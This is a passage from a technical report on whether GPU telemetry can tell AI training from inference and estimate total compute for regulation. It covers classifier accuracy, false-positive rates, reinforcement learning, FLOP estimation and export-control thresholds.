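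In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues released GPU readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a computing cluster at MIT and invited others to identify the jobs from 60 seconds of data. The seven readings were similar to NVML's and included power, temperature, utilization and memory use. Their best classifier was right about 93 percent of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job, but only 82 percent when it came from the start, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in the same way.

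This work tested whether software could identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that software can tell machine learning from other computing, but it did not test that, because all the labelled jobs were training runs. If anything, the result suggests that the readings contain more detail than a training detector needs.

### From thirty seconds of readings to 166 features

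Rahman and Tajdari cut the stream of readings into windows of 5, 15, 30 or 60 seconds and judged each window separately. Their main results use 30-second windows that begin every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. At one set of nine readings a second, a 30-second window contains 270 numbers. Software converts these into 166 summary values, called features, that a classifier can compare between windows.

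Most of the features (117) come from computing 13 ordinary statistics for each of the nine readings. These include the mean, minimum, maximum, several percentiles, the coefficient of variation and skewness. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) divided by the mean, so it measures how much a reading varies relative to its size. Skewness measures how lopsided a reading's distribution is. It is negative if a mostly high reading has occasional dips and positive if a mostly low one has occasional peaks.

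Unlike these statistics, another 15 features depend on the order of the readings. They measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a reading resembles the one taken some seconds later. Rahman and Tajdari calculate it for utilization, power and memory, with delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. An autocorrelation of 1 at five seconds means that the curve repeats every five seconds, and 0 means that a reading does not help predict the one five seconds later.

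The remaining 34 features include the following:

- **Periodicity.** A Fourier transform breaks the power curve down into regular waves of different lengths. This can reveal a cycle of, say, seven seconds, which the five fixed delays would miss.
- **Memory slope.** This is how fast memory use is rising or falling. Related features record how much it changed in the first 30 seconds and how long it took to level off, which a monitor can only know if it was running when the job began.
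- **Idle time.** These features include the share of the window in which the GPU did nothing, and how often it switched between busy and idle. Gaps between requests make both higher in lightly used inference servers.

An invented example shows why a detector needs so many. Suppose an H100 is training a model in five-second steps. In each step, the monitor reads 700 watts for four seconds, then 450 watts for one second while the GPUs exchange corrections. The window covers six of these steps. The table compares it with two windows of inference. One has the same power readings in an irregular order, as might happen when requests arrive at random. The other comes from a server with a steady queue of similar requests, which draws 450 watts for four seconds and 700 watts for one second as new prompts come in.

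| Feature of the power readings | Training | Irregular requests | Steady queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 650 W | 650 W | 500 W |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Skewness | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Autocorrelation at 5 seconds | 1 | usually near 0 | 1 |

Training and the irregular requests have the same values for all 13 ordinary statistics and differ only in the order of the readings. Autocorrelation detects that difference, but it is the same for training and the steady queue, which differ in skewness. A classifier therefore has to consider both features together. Rahman and Tajdari's comparison supports this, since a method that only adds up weighted features did about eight percentage points worse than one that can combine them in more complicated ways.

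A monitor that samples once a second can correctly record only patterns whose cycles last at least two seconds, so RoBERTa's one-second steps would disappear or show up as a false, slower wave. Large training runs often have longer steps, and pauses for checkpoints last longer too.

It isn't clear how much the detector depends on repetition. A 5-second window contains five readings, too few to show a pattern that repeats every five seconds, yet accuracy with these windows was almost as high as with 30-second ones. On ordinary workloads, the classifier probably relies mostly on the level and spread of the readings. That works well if future workloads resemble the ones it was built on, but accuracy achieved this way is weaker evidence that the software detects training itself.

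### Two forests

Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, which consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. One tree might first check whether the autocorrelation of power at five seconds is above 0.6 and, if so, whether the skewness is below zero. When the window reaches an endpoint, the tree gives it the most common label among the known examples that ended up there.

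A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the examples used to build it. A random forest reduces this problem by building each tree from a different random sample of the examples and allowing only a few randomly chosen features at each test (here, about 13 of the 166). The forest then averages the results of its 400 trees to give a probability. Gangwal et al. and Tang et al. also got their best results from random forests.

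In the version meant for real use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision between two forests. The first separates all machine learning from other work, such as scientific simulations, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. It uses all 166 features, because levels help make this distinction. For instance, a large model uses tens of gigabytes of GPU memory, while many other programs use far less.

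If the first forest classifies the window as machine learning, the second separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari built the second forest only from examples of these two kinds of work, and they removed the features that give absolute levels, such as the mean, minimum and maximum of power, memory use and clock speed. The remaining features describe the shape and timing of the readings.

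They removed the levels mainly because levels depend on the hardware and the model. An A100 reaches its limit at 400 watts, but an H100 can draw up to 700. A forest trained mostly on A100 readings might therefore classify anything near 400 watts as training, including an H100 serving a chatbot at moderate load. Gangwal and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they changed processors. Rahman and Tajdari also expect removing the levels to make training harder to disguise. However, the second forest loses some real information, since training draws more power than inference on average.

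Suppose that in the invented training window, besides the power readings in the table, the GPU shows 62 gigabytes of memory in use throughout and 100 percent utilization. The first forest uses the high power and the full memory, among other features, and gives a probability of 0.97 that the work is machine learning. The window therefore goes on to the second forest, which has no access to the 650 watts or the 62 gigabytes. From the regular five-second cycle, the brief dips and the flat memory curve, it gives a probability of 0.88 that the work is training. If the threshold is 0.5, the monitor flags the window.

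The first forest would give the window of irregular requests nearly the same result, because the levels are identical. The second might give it a probability of only 0.2. Rahman and Tajdari don't report a separate accuracy for the second forest, so it is harder to say how well this works on real data. That figure would show how well shape and timing alone can separate training from inference.

The method doesn't require NVML. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), for example, attempts a similar classification with a current probe on the GPU's power supply.

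### Is energy a basic constraint?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that higher energy use is one sign of training that no operator can remove. They write that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that the only way to avoid the extra energy is to stop updating the weights.

There is good evidence that extra arithmetic takes extra energy. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on H200s, a successor to the H100, the energy for each update rose almost linearly with the FLOP it required, at about 4.5 joules per trillion FLOP plus a fixed amount. The factor of three between training and inference assumes that the developer trains every weight. In LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains only a small set of added ones. The backward pass then skips the corrections for the fixed weights and takes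 about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is closer to twice that of inference.

A bigger problem is that a monitor measures power and cannot count tokens. A GPU that runs at 700 watts for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours whatever it is doing. In that hour it might process three million tokens of prompts or train on one million, and the power readings could be the same. Wang and colleagues saw that in both training and inference, once a GPU is near its power limit, more computation makes the job take longer but barely changes the power.

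Even with a count of tokens, the comparison only holds for inference that resembles the forward pass of training, such as processing long prompts. Generating text for a few users at a time is much less efficient and can take more energy per token than training. A formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives about 0.3 joules per token for fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on H200s with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the fixed weights. To generate one token for a single user, an H200 has to read all 16 gigabytes of that model's uncompressed weights, which takes at least 3.3 milliseconds. Even at the 121 watts the chip draws while waiting for requests, that would take 0.4 joules.

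Rahman and Tajdari support their argument with Microsoft's finding that inference uses less power. In that study, Patel and colleagues found that training clusters used up to 97 percent of their available power and inference clusters only 79 percent. They attribute the gap largely to timing. Individual servers reached similar peaks in both kinds of cluster, but in the inference clusters the peaks came at different moments and partly evened out. A detector that judges one GPU at a time therefore cannot use the gap between clusters.

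The energy argument also fits poorly with the two-stage design. Rahman and Tajdari list cumulative energy among the features hardest to evade, but over a window of fixed length, cumulative energy is average power multiplied by time (650 watts × 30 seconds = 19,500 joules in the invented example). Average power is one of the levels they removed from the second forest, which separates training from inference.

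Energy does limit the total amount of training, however. An operator who wants to perform a given number of weight updates must use energy for the arithmetic at some point, whatever the readings look like in any half-minute. To use this limit, a verifier would need a trustworthy record of how much inference the operator had done, so that it could check whether inference explains all the energy. It would also need to know how efficiently the servers ran. In Wang and colleagues' tests, handling 256 requests at once instead of one cut the energy per generated token by a factor of between 17 and 72, far larger than the factor of three that the verifier would be looking for.

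## How accurate is it, and is that enough for a data centre?

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on 1,404 runs, which took about 117 GPU-hours on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a successor to the H100 and H200. Training made up 867 of the runs, inference 352 and other computing 185. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to make training look like something else. (Runs are the safest unit to quote, because the paper's totals for the number of different workloads range from 149 to 162.)

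The classifier classified 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of windows without it. This false-positive rate matters most in a data centre that mainly runs inference.

### How new was the test data?

To get these figures, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, so no run was used for both training and testing, but the training data could still include other runs of the same program. In a stricter test, they left all runs of one ordinary workload out of training at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. This figure is only slightly lower, and it is a better guide to how the method would handle a customer's unfamiliar program.

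They also tested the classifier on each GPU model after training it on the other eight. Accuracy was 100 percent on every model except the B200, for which they give 99.8 percent in their results table and 99.4 percent in the text. A monitor could therefore probably classify workloads on a new NVIDIA GPU model without training examples from it. However, the nine models include two versions of the A100 and three closely related Hopper GPUs, so the classifier had often trained on a GPU very similar to the one in the test. When they trained it on only one model, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was still above 90 percent if that model was another data-centre GPU, but often below 50 percent if it was a consumer GPU.

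The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2 percent on training runs with types of disguise it had not seen before. Including attackers who knew how the classifier worked lowered the average to 92.2 percent, and accuracy in the worst case was 42.6 percent. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* mistakenly gives the average for this test as 98.2 percent, a figure from the five-group test, in which the classifier could learn from other runs with the same disguise.

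The published figures are not fully consistent. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier is 100 percent accurate on new runs of undisguised workloads. But every disguised run in their data is a training run, so the false positives must have come from undisguised inference and other ordinary computing. The 100 percent figure may come from a classifier trained without disguised examples.

A classifier that has learned to recognise training disguised as inference may also wrongly flag more real inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found a strong effect of this kind in two published classifiers that use a current probe instead of NVML. The first was trained only on undisguised work, and it wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the windows in which a GPU was processing prompts. The second was also trained on disguised training, and it flagged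 all of them. Kimpson tested only one small model on one GPU, so the size of the effect may be unusual. A verifier may still have to choose between a classifier that is hard to evade and one that rarely wrongly flags honest customers.

### How many flags would be wrong?

A GPU that runs only inference produces 2,880 thirty-second windows a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, about 88 of them would be false positives. A data centre with 10,000 such GPUs would produce about 880,000 false positives a day, far more than any team could investigate.

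The reliability of a flag also depends on how common training is. If a monitor checks 100,000 windows, of which 1 percent contain training, it catches 989 of the 1,000 training windows. It also flags 3.06 percent of the other 99,000, which is 3,029 windows. Only 989 of the 4,018 flags are correct, or about one in four, even though the classifier labels about 97 percent of all windows correctly.

In general, if *p* is the share of windows with training, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

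share of flags that are right = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With *r* = 0.989 and *f* = 0.0306, this gives:

| Windows that contain training | Flags that are right | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31 |

Rahman and Tajdari's test resembles the first row. More than half of their windows contained training, and 97.4 percent of the flags were right. Figures that Sastry and colleagues collected suggest training takes 10 to 40 percent of computing at large AI companies, so most flags would also be right in a data centre with an ordinary mix of work. But training is usually legal there, and a regulator would mainly want to know how large each run was.

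The lower rows are closer to a data centre whose operator has declared that it only runs inference, and to many data centres under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which lets inference continue. A training detector would be most useful in these data centres, but a flag from it would also be the weakest evidence of training there.

A monitor can avoid some false positives by requiring a higher probability of training before it flags a window, but it will then miss more training. If 1 percent of windows contain training, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 percent for half of the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be correct. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a cloud company would choose a high threshold to avoid bothering its customers, while a regulator looking for covert training would choose a low one and accept more false positives. But if each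 flag is based on a single window, a low threshold would only give the regulator more flags when it already had too many to investigate.

### Waiting for repeated flags

A monitor can collect more than thirty seconds of readings before it acts. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s need about 12 days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so a monitor could collect readings for hours and still raise the alarm on the first day. It would have less time to catch a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft begins to require approval, because the same GPUs would finish that in under three hours.

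A monitor could raise an alarm only after flagging five separate windows in a row. If its errors were independent, the chance of five false flags in a row would be 0.0306^5, or about 1 in 37 million, and ten thousand inference GPUs would cause less than one false alarm a day. The monitor would still catch nearly all long training runs, because it would flag all five windows in any given set of training windows about 95 percent of the time (0.989^5) and would get many chances.

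The errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes one window of inference look like training is often still present thirty seconds later. If each false flag had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of five in a row would be 0.0306 × 0.9^4, or about 2 percent. That is almost 750,000 times the chance if the errors were independent.

In the extreme case, a few inference services always look like training and the rest never do. A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would then mean that the same 306 of the 10,000 GPUs were always wrongly flagged as training, however long they were monitored.

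Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the false positives were spread over their runs. Their figures imply roughly 300 to 400 falsely flagged windows, and an average run produced 19 windows. The errors could therefore all have come from 15 to 20 of the 537 runs without training, if the classifier misjudged every window in them, or from several hundred runs with one error each. Requiring repeated flags before classing a run as training would fix the isolated errors but not the runs misjudged throughout.

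At least some errors seem to persist even when the classifier sees more of the same run. Accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for windows of 15 to 120 seconds, the longest tested. If errors were independent, a majority vote among three 30-second windows would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, since a classifier for longer windows has fewer examples to learn from. Still, if more data from the same run hardly helps, some workloads are probably hard to tell apart.

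Kimpson tested an alarm rule, again with a current probe. The monitor started a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when the classifier flagged three out of five consecutive windows. During about half an hour of honest text generation, it raised three false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged at most 1.5 percent of such windows, so independent errors would have led to about 0.06 alarms. Some of the difference comes from the overlap, because neighbouring windows shared four of their five seconds. Three alarms are too few to estimate the rate reliably. The same monitor raised none in more than eight hours while the GPU was idle.

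A classifier can also be wrong about a whole kind of work. Kimpson trained another classifier on recordings that followed a different group's published design, and it flagged every window in which the GPU was reading prompts. No rule about repeated flags can correct an error that occurs in every window. A classifier trained on examples of the same work on the same GPU flagged only 4 percent of those windows, but this was an easy test because it used recordings the classifier was trained on.

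A data centre could therefore avoid many persistent errors by giving the classifier examples of its own inference services. A cloud company may find this fairly easy for large customers whose work changes little. An outside verifier would first have to confirm that the examples were inference.

Persistent errors are also easier to investigate than random ones. If 306 GPUs raise false alarms because they all run the same service, an inspector may be able to clear them with one investigation. The monitor would then need a way to detect if the customer started using those GPUs for something else.

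### What the test left out

Rahman and Tajdari's test covered 117 GPU-hours of readings, which a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce in about four seconds. The runs were also short, averaging five GPU-minutes each, while a large training run lasts weeks. The start-up phase fills a large share of the windows in such short runs, so the classifier may have learned partly from signs that appear only then, such as rising memory use. Those signs would be of little use for monitoring a run in its third week.

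Rahman and Tajdari's largest test machine was a single server with eight GPUs. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, and the largest they used for inference had 671 billion. Developers train leading models on thousands of GPUs in many servers, which exchange data over a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because the GPUs communicate so much. The large, simultaneous power swings that engineers at Microsoft and elsewhere have described make this plausible, but it is still a prediction.

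The choice of inference workloads is a more serious limit. Rahman and Tajdari list several common kinds of work they did not test, including data processing, predictive analytics and inference for many users at once. An inference data centre spends much of its time serving many users at once. The 3.06 percent false-positive rate therefore comes from runs that may not resemble the work a verifier would most want to monitor, and the rate for that work could be higher or lower.

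The results also apply only to NVIDIA's chips. Rahman and Tajdari presented the paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does. They have published the code for their workloads and invited others to try to defeat the classifier.

No independent group appears to have replicated the results yet. The closest study is *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, which used power readings from a single GPU. Its verifier learned only from training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and it recognised training runs of Qwen, a family from Alibaba, as similar. Inference looked clearly different, but so did the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary. This supports the idea that training chatbot-style models produces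 a recognisable pattern, but a verifier built this way would miss some other kinds of training.

*TRACE artifact*, the released code and results of a study of monitoring on whole clusters, illustrates why it is difficult for outsiders to check such results. The cluster's operator agreed to the study but not to publishing the raw readings. The release includes 20,284 synthetic cases, but its makers warn that matching the expected answers shows only that the software is consistent with itself, not whether it can detect training.

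Outsiders could start by using Wang and colleagues' public power recordings of fine-tuning and inference to test at least the features that come from power. Rahman also plans a follow-up with six consumer GPUs and additional sensors, according to his funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. That may improve the method, but it would not be an independent check.

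### Where does reinforcement learning fit?

All of these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that a window contains either training or inference. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach language models to reason, alternates between the two. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that developers generate rollouts, the model's attempts at a task, with the same software that serves finished models to users. The GPU is doing inference during this phase, so a classifier that labels it as inference correctly describes the chip's activity.

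Generation often takes up most of a step's time. Gholipour and colleagues measured it at 49 percent of an average step, or 58 percent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. In tests on fairly small models, the share was at least 50 percent in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), 64 percent in *EfficientRollout* (2026) and 65 percent in *SRT* (2026).

The share rises as answers get longer. *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at 70 percent of computing resources when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long. With the same limit, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share of 84 percent, measured by time, for a model that writes code and 91 percent for one that solves maths problems. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95 percent.

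Most of these papers propose ways to speed up generation, which is a reason to study cases where it is slow. The shares also mostly measure time, and generation accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the time because memory speed limits it.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a project that adapted existing models to Cantonese. It is useful because the project's main aim was to build a model. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37 percent of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and 23 percent for one with 30 billion. In the second stage, which had longer answers, it took 81 and 87 percent. The project spent 1,697 GPU-hours on this kind of reinforcement learning, not counting failed attempts, and 327 on all its other training. The split between the two would be different for a developer who trained a model from scratch.

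A typical step for the smaller model in the second stage lasted 462 seconds, including 373 seconds of generation. A monitor with 30-second windows would record about twelve windows of inference, followed by about three containing the weight update and related work. If it raised an alarm only when most windows in an hour looked like training, it would miss the run even if it classified every window correctly. A rule that needed only two or three flags in a row might catch the run, but it would also raise more false alarms.

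Some developers overlap generation and weight updates to save time. If they use separate GPUs for the two tasks, some GPUs in a training run may never update a weight. A monitor that classifies each GPU separately would have no basis for flagging those GPUs.

Longer windows might help, because rollouts don't quite look like ordinary service. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, half of the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. GPUs that finish early often wait for the others. In an example from *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. A busy chatbot service would usually fill such gaps with new requests. A monitor with a window of ten or twenty minutes might therefore detect the cycle of a busy start, a long tail and an update. Rahman and Tajdari's longest window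 was two minutes, which is shorter than one full step of the Cantonese model's second stage.

A rule would also have to define whether generating text counts as training. Scher and colleagues' draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but the model's weights don't change while it generates its attempts. The same GPU could produce the same text for a customer or for the next update to the model, and the GPU's readings cannot show how the developer will use it.

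## Can telemetry show how much computing was done?

Most rules on AI training depend on the total computing used in a training run, so a regulator could not tell whether they apply from a training detector alone, even a perfect one. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10^26 FLOP. A run may occupy thousands of GPUs for months, while the training detector classifies half a minute of activity on one GPU. A monitor therefore has to estimate how much each GPU computed, and then work out which GPUs were training the same model.

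### The basic estimate

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s of each GPU × share of the peak achieved × time in seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40 percent of that peak. Each GPU then performs about 396 trillion FLOP/s, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 GPUs. If every GPU draws its maximum of 700 watts throughout, the GPUs alone use about 49 gigawatt-hours.

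A monitor can get most of these numbers fairly easily. It can count the GPUs that send readings and note when each one started and stopped working. NVML also gives the GPU's model name, and the manufacturer publishes the peak for each model.

The share of the peak is much harder to find. Developers call it model FLOPs utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes 35 to 50 percent as healthy, but the average across 608 training jobs on one of NVIDIA's clusters was only 25 percent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the steady part of pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, on NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. Slow periods after restarts reduced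 the overall average to 18 percent.

At 25 percent of the peak, the 100,000 H100s in the example would perform only 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A monitor that assumed 40 percent would wrongly conclude that the run had reached 10^26. The share of the peak can also change suddenly within one project. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job that trained a robot model on 256 H100s, in which someone had left a debugging option on. When the team removed it, the share rose by a factor of 2.5.

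NVML's GPU utilization can't fill this gap, because it only measures the share of time that a kernel was running. A job running at 25 percent of the peak can still show a utilization near 100 percent, and a monitor that put that figure into the formula would get an estimate about four times too high.

### Estimating FLOP from tensor activity

Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, estimate the share of the peak from two of DCGM's readings, tensor activity and the SM clock. An H100 has 132 SMs, and the tensor cores in each one can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. Their clock runs at up to 1,830 MHz, which gives the published peak:

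132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10^6 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

A GPU only reaches this peak if its tensor cores work in every cycle and the clock stays at its maximum. The share it achieves is therefore roughly

share of peak ≈ tensor activity × (SM clock / maximum tensor-core clock)

If the tensor cores are active in 50 percent of cycles and the clock runs at 1,464 MHz, 80 percent of their maximum, the share is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. Dividing by 1,980 MHz, the maximum for other parts of an H100's SMs, would make the estimate about 8 percent too low. The formula ignores arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but this hardly matters for language models, since nearly all of their FLOP come from matrix multiplication.

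Pedersen and colleagues first tested the method on matrix multiplications of known size, running 500 for each of seven combinations of GPU and number format. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points across these combinations. Most estimates were slightly too high because the GPU divides each matrix into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, so the tensor cores spend time on multiplications that the result doesn't need.

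They then compared the method with the figures that the training software reported for the 608 jobs, which ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s. The two averages were 25.0 and 25.1 percent, but the two figures for the same job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, a quarter of the typical value. They agreed more closely for large jobs, which matter most for thresholds. The average difference was below 5 points in every group of jobs with 512 or more GPUs.

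Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the training software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 percent of the peak, while the estimate from tensor activity was 26 percent. The software had overstated the size of some of the model's layers, and when Pedersen and colleagues corrected this, the reported figure fell to 18 percent. A developer who relied on the original figure would have unknowingly reported about three times the correct number of FLOP. This is a good reason to check developers' reports against hardware measurements.

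The estimate from tensor activity was still about 1.4 times the corrected figure for that job. An error of this size would matter little for a run far above or below a threshold, but a regulator would need other evidence to decide a close case. The study was also done on NVIDIA's own clusters, where users had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

Estimating FLOP requires less frequent readings than recognising training does. The clock speed can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, and DCGM reports it only at the moment of each reading, but the resulting errors average out. With readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, Pedersen and colleagues could expect an error of at most about 0.2 percentage points from these clock changes. But the monitor does need DCGM or GPM, because the nine basic readings don't include tensor activity.

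### Which operations count?

Tensor activity measures the share of time the tensor cores were working, but not how many operations they performed per cycle, which depends on the number format. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. On the GB200, a newer NVIDIA product, the peak for one 4-bit format is four times the 16-bit peak. A monitor that assumes 16-bit numbers could therefore underestimate the FLOP by a factor of two or four.

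Pedersen and colleagues saw a version of this problem in about 30 days of data from a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The developers normally used a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but sometimes switched to 16-bit numbers alone to look for faults. The FLOP per second stayed roughly constant, but its share of the peak rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. Someone monitoring that share without knowing about the switch would have wrongly concluded that computing had increased.

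If a verifier knows the mixture of number formats, it can calculate a combined peak. Suppose a GPU does half of its FLOP with 16-bit numbers, at a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, and half with 8-bit numbers, at a peak of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s. The combined peak is 1 / (0.5/2,500 + 0.5/5,000), or about 3,333 trillion FLOP/s. This is lower than the simple average of 3,750 trillion because the GPU spends twice as long on the 16-bit half.

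Which operations to include is also a legal question. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. With full recomputation, a training step includes two forward passes and a backward pass, which takes about a third more arithmetic than a step without recomputation.

The hardware performs extra operations for recomputation, but developers usually leave them out when they report a model's FLOP. *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes them, for example. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' cases, the software for training a video model reported 26 percent of the peak, while the tensor-activity estimate was 34 percent. Including recomputation raised the software's figure to 33 percent.

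Whether recomputation counts could decide whether a rule applies. A training run that needs 8 × 10^25 FLOP without recomputation could require about 1.07 × 10^26 with it. Executive Order 14110 referred only to "integer or floating-point operations", which left unclear which total counted. Any rule that a regulator plans to check with telemetry should specify this.

A verifier could also compare the telemetry estimate with the developer's description of the run. The rule of thumb from the start of the report, 6 × weights × tokens, gives the expected FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the calculation should include only those. If the telemetry total is much higher, recomputation, failed attempts or restarts may explain the difference, but so might an undeclared second model.

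### Can energy give the total instead?

A monitor with only the nine basic readings would have to estimate FLOP from energy, and the energy used per FLOP varies a lot between workloads. The H100s in the example use 700 watts for 396 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.8 joules per trillion FLOP. Wang and colleagues measured about 4.5 joules per trillion FLOP when they fine-tuned models on H200s. The same 49 gigawatt-hours could therefore supply 10^26 FLOP at the first rate or 3.9 × 10^25 at the second.

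Energy is even weaker evidence if the operator may be hiding work. According to calculations in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, based on measurements of A100s, a verifier who sees only total power cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. That limit falls to 0.059 times capacity if the verifier has extra rights, such as re-running the declared work and observing the clock speed, and if several assumptions about the hidden work and the GPU's idle power hold.

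Both numbers are upper limits from tests on individual GPUs, so they don't show how much work an operator could hide in a data centre. But even a small fraction of a very large data centre's capacity is a lot of computing. Running at peak, 100,000 H100s could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the limit of 0.059 applied to them, the hidden work could amount to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

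### Thresholds on capacity

A rule can avoid estimating FLOP by limiting the computing power a customer can access. The United States introduced a threshold of this kind in November 2026. The National Law Review (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said the rule should stop foreign customers from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip exports.

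A chip's TPP is its peak in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so a total TPP of 12 million corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch. The number format, which makes FLOP hard to estimate, doesn't affect the H100's TPP, because using 8-bit numbers doubles its operations per second but halves the number of bits.

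The two kinds of threshold affect different customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the US rule as based on the computing power that a customer can access, so idle GPUs count as much as busy ones. At 40 percent of their peak, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The US rule can therefore apply to a customer long before the customer could train a model that large, and also to a customer that never trains anything.

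Telemetry could help check the US threshold by showing how many GPUs of each model are connected in the part of a data centre that a customer uses. It could also show when that number changes, which is useful because the rule covers changes after the chips are installed. These checks don't need power curves or a training detector, and an ordinary inventory might work as well. Telemetry can't show where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so the data centre still has to check the customer's identity. The type of work matters mainly for an exemption for commercial recommender systems.

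The threshold also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. GPU readings might reveal that two sites are training one model together, but sites can share chatbot requests without their GPUs following the same pattern. Network records would probably be better evidence of a link.

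### Which GPUs belong to the same run?

To apply a threshold on computing use, the monitor has to add up the computing done on the right set of GPUs. A cloud company can start with its billing records, but one customer may be training several models at once, and an outside verifier may not trust the operator's records.

The timing of the readings could help separate the runs, because GPUs that train a model together draw less power at the same moments. GPUs in the same run would stay synchronised for days. Two separate runs with steps of 5.00 and 5.05 seconds might briefly look synchronised, but they would drift out of sync and back about every eight minutes.

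A monitor could therefore group GPUs whose power curves stay aligned for several hours, provided the servers' clocks agree closely. The method seems plausible, but Rahman and Tajdari's tests on single servers provide no evidence that it works across a data centre. The method could also miss GPUs that only generate attempts in reinforcement learning, because their power use need not rise and fall in step with that of the others.

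Synchronised readings can't link work that happens at different times. A developer may pretrain a model with one cloud company in March and fine-tune it with another in June, and a rule based on total computing would count both. Some developers might deliberately divide a run to keep each part below the rule's threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement.

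Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect divided runs if each one classified its own workloads and shared the results. Each company would compare its workloads with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of connections between servers. A workload that exceeded all three limits would count as training, and a workload that exceeded only one or two would count as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 at this stage, so that the parts of a larger run still appear in the records.

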